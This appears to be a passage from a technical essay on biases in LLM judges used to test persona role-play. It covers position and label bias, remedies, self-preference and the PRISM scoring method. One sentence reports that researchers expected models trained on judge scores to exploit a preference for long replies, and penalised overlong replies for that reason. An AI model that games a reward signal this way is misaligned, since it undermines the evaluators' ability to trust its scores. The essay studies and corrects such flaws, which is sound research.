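Zheng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the PriDe correction method, concluded that option letters matter more than positions. According to the summary of their results in *GYROval*, moving the letters to different places hardly changed how unevenly the models chose, but removing them made a large difference. Removing them reduced a measure of how much accuracy varies with the correct letter from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct. The letter chosen most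 often also differed between models. On 1,000 questions with equal numbers of correct answers under each letter, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%.

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They gave models lists of up to 160 numbered candidates, and the models favoured those near the top. They then reversed the numbering, so that the first candidates had the highest numbers. The models still favoured the top of the list, which a bias towards small numbers would not easily explain.

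These results don't necessarily conflict, because Zheng and colleagues tested older models on short lettered lists, while Lin and colleagues tested newer models on much longer numbered lists. A model may well be biased toward answering "A" without being similarly biased toward "117".

Jeong and colleagues removed the labels and shuffled the options, separately and together, but their experiment doesn't settle the question. They measured how far a model's choices were from an even split among the four positions, with 0 meaning perfectly even. For Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU, the figure was 0.0191 in the original format, 0.0101 without labels, and 0.0033 with labels but a shuffled order. The drop to 0.0033 probably occurred because the original questions had more correct answers in some positions than in others. It can't mean that shuffling removed a position bias, because a model that favors the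 first position should keep choosing it after a shuffle.

With the labels removed and the order shuffled, Haiku's accuracy dropped from 67.6% to 23.8%. Jeong and colleagues take the lower score as the model's true level of knowledge, but a scoring error seems more likely. Either change alone lowered Haiku's accuracy by at most three points. With both changes, all four models they tested fell to between 23% and 26%, about what random guessing would give. These included Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had scored 84.9%. Marking the shuffled answers against the original key would produce this result.

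A tester who rotates the candidates under fixed letters doesn't need to know whether a judge is biased by position or by label, because each candidate appears equally often in each position and under each letter. The difference matters for a simpler remedy such as removing the letters, which will do little if the judge favours the top of the list.

### How large the bias is

Early studies reported alarmingly large order effects. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) are the usual source for a figure of 75%, which *GYROval* describes as the largest loss of performance after reordering and *SCOPE* as the largest gain. Either way, the figure is an extreme and comes from old models.

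Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough recent measurements in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They tested models on about 14,000 English MMLU questions with the correct answer always under A, then always under B, then C, then D. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first, and some runs included five worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst answer positions.

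| Model | Direct | Direct, with examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, which is true of the extremes. But when the models answered directly without examples, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 a larger gap than its predecessor. Reasoning before answering reduced bias more reliably, though not with GPT-5.2. In its thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering, DeepSeek-V3.2 was nearly unaffected by option position. Since the option letters were always in alphabetical order, the gaps may come from position bias, label bias or both.

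Worked examples can also introduce bias. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy dropped by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in the examples may have been unevenly distributed. Adding an example raised accuracy in PersonaEval, which is a reason to include examples in a judge's prompt, but testers should vary where the correct candidate appears.

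The gap also varies with the language of the test. When the models reasoned without examples, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. Nearly half of Ditto's test characters and all of PersonaEval's drama items are Chinese, so checking only English items would not be enough for tests like these.

Jeong and colleagues moved the correct answers to the positions that each model had chosen least often. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%, while LLaMA 3 8B lost 6.1 percentage points, Gemini 1.5 Flash 3.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 2.0. Lelièvre and colleagues swapped the correct answer into each of the four positions and found that some models chose D too rarely. They note that their method cannot separate the effect of the letter from that of the position. The models' scores on the original exam were close to their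 averages over the four positions, because the exam had roughly equal numbers of correct answers under each letter.

Other studies report small effects. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models social dilemmas with ten possible answers, each reflecting the values of a different group of cultures. They describe the effects of order as negligible, which on their scale means a Cramér's V (a measure of how far the choices depart from an even split) below 0.10. With ten options, a model could choose one position almost 19% of the time, nearly twice an even share, and stay below that limit. Such a bias might hardly change a ranking of cultures when the order is balanced, as it was here, but it would matter a great deal in an identification test with a fixed order.

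None of these studies asked a judge to identify a character. Most used exam questions, and the others used medical diagnoses, document searches or dilemmas with no correct answer. Their numbers may not apply to persona tests, because persona descriptions are longer than most exam options and a judge's familiarity with a famous character may outweigh any position preference. A tester can measure the bias directly by running the persona test with the true speaker in each position.

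The same items should appear in all four places. If each place has its own 100 items and the judge's true accuracy is 70% everywhere, chance alone will produce a gap of about nine points between the best and worst places. Using the same items, as Li and colleagues did, removes most of this noise.

### More candidates

Lin and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 5 to 160 and measured how much accuracy fell. In one of their tasks, the model had to find the passage that answered a question. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions. The last column gives the accuracy that the d′ formula predicts for 160 candidates from the result with 5, assuming the model can tell a right passage from a wrong one equally well in both cases.

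| Model | 5 candidates | 160 candidates | Predicted for 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 99.3% | 91.2% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.3% | 62.2% | 65% |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.0% | 28.7% | 43% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to a weakness in comparing many candidates. But for Qwen3 and Llama, the decline is about what one would expect if the models compared candidates as well as before and had more chances to choose a wrong one. Only Phi-4-mini did much worse. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, also fell further than predicted on a diagnosis task, from 98.5% with five candidates to 49.0% with 640. The formula predicts about 71% with 640 candidates, but this estimate is rough because it is based on only 200 cases.

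Longer prompts don't explain the decline on the passage task. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to a short list never changed Llama's accuracy there by more than two points. On the diagnosis task, the same filler lowered its accuracy by 3.5 to 8.5 points, so length may have contributed to the decline there.

Position bias also grew with the length of the list. With 160 possible diagnoses, 81% of Llama's choices came from the first fifth of the list, compared with 69% for Phi-4-mini and 46% for Qwen3-30B, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Lin and colleagues took a list without its correct answer, noted which wrong answer the model chose, and then inserted the correct one at different positions. The model chose the same wrong answer more often when the correct one came later in the list.

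A tester who lists the whole cast of a long novel should expect the major characters to benefit if they come first, though most identification tests have far fewer candidates. Even one extra option can change which position the model favours. Jeong and colleagues asked models to choose between random strings of letters, so only position or label could guide the choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo most often picked the first of four options, but with five it favoured the fourth or last. Adding "generic assistant" to a list of four could therefore shift the bias from the start of the list towards the end.

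### Neighbours and wording

The order of the wrong candidates can also matter, and no one placement of the most similar candidate suits every model. Jeong and colleagues used a text-embedding model to find the wrong answer most similar to the right one, then placed it either next to the right answer or apart from it. Separating the two reduced the share of Claude 3 Haiku's errors that went to the similar answer from 42% to 33% and hardly changed its accuracy. For LLaMA 3 8B, it raised that share from 39% to 44% and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

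Simple rotation doesn't deal with this. In the four rotated lists for "Gone six", Vane comes directly after Tarrant in every list except the one he heads. Rahman and Salam used a more careful arrangement, in which every option appears once in each place and every pair of neighbours occurs equally often. For the harbour characters, these four orders have the same property:

- Tarrant, Vane, Harker, Osric
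- Vane, Osric, Tarrant, Harker
- Osric, Harker, Vane, Tarrant
- Harker, Tarrant, Osric, Vane

They cost no more than an ordinary rotation, so there's little reason not to use them.

Reordering the options cannot remove a judge's preference for longer or more detailed descriptions, because a description has the same length and detail in every position. If Tarrant's profile has three sentences and Harker's has one, a judge with this preference will favour Tarrant in all four orders, and the verdict will look reliable. The tester therefore has to write descriptions of similar length and detail. If each candidate is the right answer equally often, the bias will not inflate the overall score, but the scores for individual characters will still be wrong.

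### Why close candidates make the bias worse

A judge with a mild preference for the first place will usually still name the right speaker if the alternative is absurd. The preference matters when the evidence is nearly balanced. The signal-detection model from earlier can show by how much. With two candidates, let b be a fixed bonus that the judge adds to its impression of whichever comes first. Its accuracy is then

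Φ((d′ + b)/√2) when the right candidate comes first, and

Φ((d′ − b)/√2) when the right candidate comes second.

For b = 0.5 and an easy pair with d′ = 3, these come to 99% and 96%, a gap of three points. For a hard pair with d′ = 0.5, they come to 76% and 50%, so the same small preference causes a gap of 26 points.

Position bias is therefore likely to distort results most on the items that test commitments best, such as those that list Tarrant with Nan Coyle, the pilot who sails for money. If Tarrant is always listed first and the role-player has Tarrant take the double fee, a preference for the first option may lead the judge to choose Tarrant instead of Coyle and miss the broken commitment. A tester who replaces an astronaut with Coyle should measure position bias again, since a small gap on the easy list is weak evidence of a small gap on the hard one.

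### Comparing two replies

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two replies and chooses the one that fits the character better. Suppose two role-players are equally good, and the judge decides on merit in 60% of pairs, splitting these evenly between them, but picks the first reply in the other 40%. The role-player whose replies always come first will win 30% + 40% = 70% of the comparisons, and the other will win 30%. A tester who used only one order could therefore wrongly conclude that one role-player is clearly better.

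Running each pair in both orders gives each system 50% and shows how often the verdict changes with the order. This *conflict rate* is 40% for the judge in the example. *GYROval* recommends it for tests with no answer key, where it is impossible to check whether accuracy depends on position. The check would also suit Maiya and colleagues' test, in which a judge decides which of two traits a model chose to adopt, because a preference for the first trait could otherwise bias the ratings.

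With a limited budget, extra judge calls are better used to swap the order of the options than to repeat the same order. *GYROval* reports a comparison of the two approaches by Wang and colleagues. With GPT-4 as the judge, six repeated judgements agreed with human verdicts 60.9% of the time, and using both orders at the same cost raised this to 62.5%. With ChatGPT, agreement rose from 55.6% to 58.7%. The gains were small and agreement remained low, so most of the disagreement with people had causes other than order.

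Counting a changed verdict as a tie is sensible, but the tester should report how many ties result. A judge that reverses its verdict on half the pairs provides less information than one that does so on one in twenty, even if both produce the same ranking.

### Remedies and what they cost

The table compares the number of judge calls needed for 500 items with four candidates. The figures for the prior over labels and for null prompts follow the accounting in *SCOPE*.

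| Method | Judge calls | Exposes guesses on single items |
|---|---|---|
| One random order per item | 500 | No |
| Estimating a prior over labels (PriDe) | 525 | No |
| Null prompts and chosen places (SCOPE) | 1,500 | No |
| Four rotations or balanced orders | 2,000 | Yes |
| All 24 orders | 12,000 | Yes |

Every test should put the options in a new random order for each item, since this adds no expense. The average score is then fair, because a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right whichever position the judge favours. For the judge that knows 60% of the answers, the expected score is again 70%. On a test of 100 items, though, luck in the placement would typically move the score by two or three points either way. The tester also can't tell which ten of the 70 correct picks were guesses.

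Rotation removes that luck and shows which answers were guesses, but it multiplies the number of runs by the number of candidates. Testing every order is rarely worthwhile, since five candidates have 120 orders and ten have over 3.6 million. A compromise is to run each item with its candidates in one random order and rotate them only for a sample of items. If the rotated sample shows little bias, the single-order scores are probably good enough.

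PriDe estimates the judge's preference for each label from a small share of the items, then uses these estimates, called priors, to correct the judge's answers on the rest. Suppose the priors for labels A to D are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the judge assigns the candidates on one item probabilities of 0.44, 0.36, 0.10 and 0.10. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.1, 1.8, 0.5 and 0.5, so the verdict changes from A to B. The method takes little computation, but it requires the judge's internal probabilities, which companies that host models rarely provide. It also assumes that the preference is about the same for every item and list.

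SCOPE estimates preferences from 1,000 null prompts, the choices between random strings, and then puts the correct answer in each place with a probability inversely proportional to the judge's preference for it. If p₁ to pₙ are the preferences for n places, a guess is right with probability

n / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ),

which is never more than 1/n. Jeong and colleagues present this limit as an advantage over random shuffling. But random shuffling makes the probability exactly 1/n for every judge, whereas under SCOPE it depends on how biased the judge is. With preferences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a guess is right 19% of the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they report a rate of 0.4%. Two judges that both recognise 60% of speakers could therefore score 60% and 70% because one has stronger preferences than the other. That makes the method a poor choice for comparing judges.

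For long lists, Lin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B choose from several shuffled versions of the list and then decide between its choices. With 160 candidates, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 76.5%, using an average of 5.8 calls per item. But they also report 54.4% over five random seeds for what appears to be the same setting, which would mean no improvement. Another method divides the candidates into small groups and advances the winner of each. It reached 71.0% with 42 calls per item, but a correct candidate that loses an early round can't return.

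Changing the prompt is less dependable than reordering the options. *GYROval* reports that neither telling the model the options were in random order nor asking it to reason removed the bias in Zheng and colleagues' study. Reasoning did help the newer models that Li and colleagues tested, so it is worth using alongside reordering when the extra text is practical.

#### Keeping only verdicts that survive

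A stricter rule accepts a verdict only if the judge names the same candidate in every order. In the example, this keeps the 60% of items that the judge recognises, and its verdicts on them are all correct. The tester should report the other 40% as unidentified. If the tester leaves them out, a role-player whose replies become blander may keep a perfect score on fewer and fewer items. Leaving them out would also reward caricature, because distinctive replies are the most likely to pass the rule.

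Requiring agreement in all four orders may be too strict for a judge whose answers vary slightly at random. If the judge names the right candidate 95% of the time in each order, and its errors are independent, it will be right in all four only 81% of the time. Accepting three votes out of four raises this to 99%, and still rejects a judge that always picks the first name, which gives each candidate one vote.

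Reordering the options can't correct a judge that identifies personas by dialect. Such a judge will choose Tarrant in all four orders, even when she agrees to sail into the fog.

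## Other judge biases and the alternative of ratings

A rating judge reads one reply and one persona description and grades how well they match. It needs no distractors, so the choice and order of candidates can't affect the result. It can also handle lines such as "Gone six", which could come from more than one character. Pairwise comparison also needs no distractors, but the order of the two replies still matters.

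However, a rating can't be checked against a correct answer, as the name chosen in an identification test can. Each judge applies its own standard for how well a reply must fit the character to earn a 4 out of 5, and qualities that have little to do with the character can influence the rating.

### What can move a rating

Some judges are lenient. This does little harm when a tester only wants to rank role-players, provided that all of them benefit equally. It matters more when a developer sets a pass mark, because a lenient judge passes more of the replies that are out of character, which means a high value of f in the correction formula for judge errors. Leniency can also push so many grades to the top of the scale that they no longer distinguish between replies. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025), Gemini 2.0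 Flash gave every line in a training simulation the maximum grade for understandability.

Bias toward fluent replies is a particular problem when judging role-play. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li and colleagues argue that judges who give one overall grade tend to overrate replies that are polished and helpful but out of character. Harker, the deckhand, rarely finishes a sentence, so a role-player that tidied up his speech would portray him less well but might get a higher grade.

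Length can affect ratings as well. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings of models' verbosity with the length of their responses. The correlation was 0.87 for model judges and 0.44 for people, so the model judges' ratings were much closer to a word count. If a judge also gives long replies higher scores, a model that plays a terse character such as Tarrant well will lose marks for it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CPO*, trained role-playing models on a judge's scores. They expected the models to exploit such a preference, so they subtracted a penalty from the scores of overlong replies.

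Ratings of single replies are also unstable. Ye and colleagues describe a reply that might score 0.8 one time and 0.7 or 0.9 another. Noise of this size can badly harm training, because a common method scores several replies to the same prompt, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. If four equally good replies get 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and, by luck, 0.9, the last one receives the same training signal as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1.

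Their remedy is to have the judge score all the replies to a prompt together. They tested this on five replies in each of 50 dialogue contexts. Scoring in groups raised the correlation with human scores by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B. However, a reply's score may now depend on the others in its group. A mediocre imitation of Tarrant, for example, may get a high score when the other four replies are worse. Identification scores depend on the distractors in a similar way.

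### When the judge and the role-player are related

A judge may favour text that it or a related model wrote. To measure this *self-preference*, a tester has to rule out the simpler explanations that the favoured text is better or that the judge rates all text highly.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* how easily quality can distort the measurement. They had judges from four open-weight model families compare answers to 194 prompts, and each judge saw every pair of families in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, because a smaller or larger model from the same family wrote the answers that represented its family. A family's *support* from a judge is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

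Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias toward its own model family by comparing its support for that family with the other three judges' support for the same family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% support, and the other judges gave it 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7%, and the others gave it 42.1%. Both judges therefore had a bias of 7.6 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would have mixed bias with answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's were the worst. That comparison gives 16.0 points for the Qwen judge and −0.4 for the Yi judge.

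The first measure fails because it mixes the strength of a family's answers with its judge's bias. Let b be the general strength of a family's answers, relative to the average, and let γ be the extra support that its own judge gives it. With four families, the first measure equals 4/3 × (b + γ), while the second equals 4/3 × γ. The first measure therefore overstates the bias when a family is strong and understates it when the family is weak. By the second measure, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

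The preference for same-family answers may come from familiarity. On average, the judge assigned tokens in same-family answers about twice the probability it assigned tokens in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the estimated family effect fell by 61%, though they do not claim that familiarity is the cause.

#### Ratings and checklists

Careful criteria reduce self-preference less than one might hope. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges that mark each item on a checklist as met or not met. To separate self-preference from leniency, they took the items that an answer had failed and divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. The ratio is 1 for a judge that is equally lenient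 to every model, and 1.5 for a judge that passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of the others'.

Many judges had ratios above 1 even when a program could check the items, such as an instruction to use no commas. GPT-5 had the largest ratio, 20 on coding tests, but 97% of its verdicts there were correct, so the ratio describes uncommon errors. On a medical chat benchmark with more subjective items, self-preference moved models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. The bias was stronger for items about communication than for items about accuracy. This is worrying for persona tests because much of a portrayal lies in how the character communicates. Two Llama 4 models, however, were stricter with themselves than with others on that benchmark.

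Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in ratings or checklists. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced it but didn't remove it. Voting also can't remove a bias that all the judges share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not.

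Some apparent self-preference may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge is likely to misjudge answers to questions it got wrong itself. The paper proposes, as a baseline, measuring how often the judge prefers an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability. In role-play, a model that wrongly predicts Tarrant would sail for enough money will play her that way and then approve of the same behavior as a judge, so the score will be wrong even if the judge doesn't favor its own work.

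#### Hiding the author's name

Hiding which model wrote a reply may do little to stop a judge from favouring its own generated text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did, even with the models' names hidden. Showing the names made the bias about 8% smaller. The judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers.

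*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the source. However, the judges were scoring selections that models had made, not text that models had written. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Judges could still prefer their own text when the source is hidden if they respond to familiar writing as well as to labels, because hiding the names removes only the labels.

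#### What this does to a persona test

In a rating test, self-preference could raise the scores of role-players related to the judge. It could also affect characters differently. If judges favour text they find predictable, a thick dialect may lower Tarrant's scores, while a lapse into ordinary assistant prose may raise a reply's score. None of these studies tested role-play, so the size of such an effect is unknown. In a pairwise test, the bias would directly favour one role-player over another.

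An identification judge chooses between characters, so a preference for one model's prose doesn't favour any particular candidate. But a judge related to the role-playing model may associate the same traits with a character. If both models associate harbour pilots with the word "mate", the judge will recognise an imitation that a person or another model might not. In Ditto's test, GPT-4-Turbo judged its own role-play and scored it well below Qwen-Max's. A judge can be biased and still give itself a low score, as the Yi judge shows, so only a second judge's scores could show whether GPT-4-Turbo was biased.

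A simple check for whether judges favor their own model family uses two role-players and a judge from each one's family. Suppose judge A gives role-player A an average of 4.4 and role-player B 4.1, while judge B gives both 4.0. Judge A scores role-player A 0.4 higher than judge B does, and role-player B 0.1 higher. The difference of 0.3 can't come from general leniency or from the quality of the replies. It is the sum of the two judges' preferences for their own families, and a third judge from an unrelated family would help to divide it between them.

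### PRISM

Li and colleagues designed PRISM, released in August 2026, to replace the single overall grade. It divides fidelity into three dimensions from a theory of how language works in social settings. *Task framing* is what the speaker is trying to do in the exchange, *interpersonal stance* is the attitude towards the other person, and *linguistic style* is the wording.

For each dimension, the tester writes three descriptions: one that fits the persona (A), one for a reply that is mixed or hard to read (B), and one that doesn't fit (C). For the stance of a very agreeable person, A describes someone warm and accommodating, and C someone blunt. The judge sees the conversation, the reply and the descriptions in random order. PRISM doesn't ask it to write a verdict. It reads the score s that the model assigns internally to each label and turns the three scores into probabilities:

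q(A) = exp(s_A) / [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C)].

The final score is the average of q(A) over the three dimensions. Computing it requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so Li and colleagues ran PRISM on open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families.

Separate scores can show where a portrayal goes wrong, but averaging them lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another. Suppose the reply in which Tarrant takes the double fee gets 0.10 for task framing, 0.60 for stance and 0.95 for style, an average of 0.55. The stiff refusal in Vane's manner might get 0.90, 0.45 and 0.05, an average of 0.47. PRISM would then rank the reply that betrays Tarrant's principle higher. A tester who requires a minimum score on every dimension, as OSPD does, would accept neither reply.

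To check whether the separate scores identify the right problem, three annotators marked which of the three dimensions were wrong in each of 450 replies. PRISM's lowest-scoring dimension was among those they marked in 63% to 75% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This is well above chance if they usually marked one dimension, since guessing would then be right a third of the time, but if they usually marked two, guessing would be right two-thirds of the time, about as often as PRISM.

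#### Three benchmarks with hard negatives

Li and colleagues tested PRISM on *hard negatives*, which are replies that suit the conversation but not the persona. They made most of these replies by swapping parts of existing examples. Each example in Big5-CHAT, their source for two of the benchmarks, has a personality profile, a conversation and a reply written for that profile.

In the easy set, each reply is paired with its true profile and with the opposite profile, such as low openness instead of high openness. The judge rates the reply against each profile separately and should give the true one a higher score. This is close to an identification test with two candidates, except that the judge sees the candidates one at a time.

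The hard set has two negatives for each true example, one with the reply replaced by one written for a different trait and one with the profile replaced by one with a different trait. In the paper's example, a very agreeable author thanks a friend for his help with her book. The first negative gives her the reply of an extravert, who also thanks the friend but then invites him to dinner and drinks. The second attributes her original reply to a highly neurotic person.

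These hard negatives are less certain to be wrong than the opposites. Someone can be both agreeable and neurotic, and anxious people thank their friends too. Three graduate students rated a sample of 50 groups and gave the true examples 4.21 out of 5 on average and the negatives 2.24. But a judge's high rating of a hard negative may sometimes be correct.

The third benchmark, Social-Persona, uses characters from SocialBench, with three wrong replies for each right one. The table gives two measures for each set. The *pair score* is the share of comparisons in which the true example scores higher than a negative, with ties counting as half. *Strict group accuracy* is the share of groups in which the true example scores higher than every negative. The direct ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5.

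| Evaluator | Easy: pair | Easy: strict | Hard: pair | Hard: strict | Social: pair | Social: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, rating | 70.9 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 3.9 | 73.3 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 93.3 | 93.3 | 75.9 | 60.3 | 89.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5, rating | 85.9 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 36.5 | 84.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 97.6 | 97.6 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 91.1 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.4, rating | 98.5 | 97.0 | 78.9 | 44.6 | 92.5 | 69.0 |
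| People (50 groups per set) | 99.6 | 98.0 | 90.5 | 75.0 | 96.9 | 87.0 |

By strict accuracy, GPT-5.4 falls from 97.0% on the easy set to 44.6% on the hard set, where the much older Qwen2.5 reaches 68.2% with PRISM. By pair score, the two models are only two points apart on the hard set, and GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead on the other two.

#### How ties lower strict accuracy

The two measures disagree so much because of ties. A judge that rates both the true example and a negative example 4 out of 5 gets half a point in the pair score and nothing in strict accuracy. Such ties are common with whole-number ratings but almost never occur with PRISM, which averages probabilities.

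On the easy set, each group has only one negative, so the share of ties can be calculated from the table. The pair score is wins plus half the ties, and strict accuracy is wins alone. For Qwen's ratings, the unrounded figures are 85.85 and 77.80, so ties make up 2 × (85.85 − 77.80) = 16.1% of the groups. Qwen ranked the wrong profile higher in only 6.1%. PRISM raised Qwen's strict accuracy by 19.8 points, of which about eight came from no longer losing credit for ties and the other 12 or so from better discrimination.

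For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 97% wins, 3% ties and no losses, meaning that it never rated the wrong profile above the right one. PRISM with Qwen rated the wrong profile higher in 2.4% of groups, but its strict accuracy is higher than GPT-5.4's.

Llama's 3.9% on the hard set is the clearest sign that something other than poor judgement is involved, because random scores without ties would put the true example first in a third of the groups.

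With two negatives per group, the exact number of ties on the hard set is unknown, but the scores limit the possible range. If a judge fails a group without any ties, it has won at most one of the two comparisons, so its pair score for that group is at most 0.5. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.62 in the groups it failed, so it must have beaten one negative and tied with the other in at least 26% of all groups. Breaking every tie at random would raise its expected strict accuracy from 44.6% to between 58% and 67%, and shrink PRISM's lead over GPT-5.4 from 24 points to between one and ten.

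PRISM still improves Qwen. Breaking ties at random would raise Qwen's own ratings to between 43% and 60% on the hard set, at least eight points below PRISM. The main comparison doesn't show how much of that gain comes from the three dimensions, because it has no control that gets a fine-grained score from the ordinary rating prompt. A tester could get one by weighting each grade from 1 to 5 by the probability the model assigns to it. Li and colleagues' single-dimension results suggest that the dimensions contribute only part of the gain. On the hard set, Qwen's pair score was 72 with ordinary ratings, between 77 and 79 with any one PRISM dimension, and 81 with all three.

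PRISM also has an advantage over the rating judge on the easy set. Its description that doesn't fit (C) is the opposite pole of the same trait, which is the profile that the negative uses. The PRISM prompt therefore includes both profiles, while the rating prompt includes only one. This may be a good reason to use PRISM when the likely failure is known in advance. On the hard set, the negatives involve other traits, so the descriptions reveal less about the correct answer, and PRISM's scores are much lower.

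#### Scales and temperature

Li and colleagues also changed the rating scale from five points to seven, and the judges' pair scores and strict accuracy shifted noticeably, although the replies and the models were the same. Rating accuracy also varied with the judge's temperature, which they tested from 0.2 to 1.0. Two role-player scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same judge, scale and settings.

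PRISM avoids both problems because it has no numbered scale and uses probabilities without sampling an answer. Its scores also varied less between models. On the hard set, pair scores for the three open models ranged from 57.5 to 71.7 with ratings and from 71.7 to 80.9 with PRISM. But PRISM's results may depend on how the tester words the descriptions. When a model's probabilities aren't available, a tester can sample the rating several times and average the results, which also breaks many of the ties.

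#### A benchmark where style is enough

On Social-Persona, linguistic style had a higher pair score than task framing or stance for all three open models. For Llama and Mistral, style alone also did better than the PRISM average of all three dimensions, with pair scores of 91 versus 89 for Llama and 92 versus 87 for Mistral.

The likely reason is that Li and colleagues took these items from the part of SocialBench that tests role style. In the printed example, a user tells Pinocchio that she saw a deer and some birds but nothing as exciting as a talking cricket. In the right reply, Pinocchio finds magic in ordinary animals. In one wrong reply he also calls the animals amazing, but in a folksy voice, and in another he praises the "serene experience" of watching wildlife. Pinocchio doesn't have to make a decision or defend a belief, so the replies differ mainly in how he talks.

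A judge can therefore do very well on this benchmark without considering what a character would do. This result depends on how the wrong replies differ from the right ones, so it doesn't show that style is the most important part of a persona. Stance was the best single dimension for Qwen and Mistral on the easy set, and no dimension was consistently ahead on the hard set.

### Agreement with people

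Researchers usually defend a rating judge by saying that it agrees with human raters. Three studies of role-play have tested this agreement, with quite different questions and measures.

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt used a simulated negotiation from a company that makes communication training. For each of 23 turns, about half of the 38 participants compared a scripted line with one from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, and later rated both. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each pair 50 times in random order. The share of its votes for the Llama line correlated with the share of people who preferred that line (r = 0.66). This is encouraging, but with 23 turns the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.33 to 0.84.

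Gemini's ratings of overall quality correlated with people's at 0.52. The correlation was 0.63 for the scripted lines alone and −0.001 for the model-written lines. A persona test needs a judge that can tell a model's better lines from its worse ones, and Gemini showed no measurable ability to do this. With six rated examples, the correlation for model-written lines rose to 0.66, but the examples came from the same conversation, so the improvement may not carry over to a new one.

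None of the ratings measured persona consistency. The closest was whether a line used background knowledge well, including the role description. The six examples lowered Gemini's agreement with people on that rating from 0.48 to 0.21, while its agreement on overall quality rose. People's ratings of overall quality followed how interesting they found a line more closely than anything else they rated, so a judge can come to agree with them about quality by learning what interests them.

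Ye and colleagues tested judges on whole conversations in CharacterArena. Two role-players play the same character in the same scenario with the same simulated user, and a judge picks the better conversation. Five people labelled 200 such pairs. DeepSeek-R1, the best of three judges, matched them on 73.9% of the pairs where all five agreed. Random guessing would have matched them on about half if ties weren't an option. All three judges did worse on pairs where the five people disagreed.

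In a human evaluation, three graduate students also preferred the role-player trained with Ye and colleagues' method, but by a smaller margin than the model judge did. Ye and colleagues partly attribute the smaller margin to disagreement among the students, who had a moderate kappa of 0.473 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Random disagreement would pull the result towards an even split. The margin may also be smaller because the role-player was trained on scores from another language model, and so learned qualities that model judges score higher than people do.

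*PsyMem* (Cheng, Qin et al., 2025) comes closest to testing commitments. GPT-4o rated characters from 1 to 5 on 26 indicators of personality, values, leadership and behaviour in conflicts. The cosine similarity between its ratings and people's was between 0.96 and 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. This is weak evidence of agreement, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. If people's ratings are divided evenly among 2, 3 and 4, a judge that always answers 3 gets 0.96. If people give 4, 2, 4, 2 and the judge gives the exact reverse, the similarity is still 0.80. Correlation would reveal both failures, since it is undefined for the first judge and −1 for the second.

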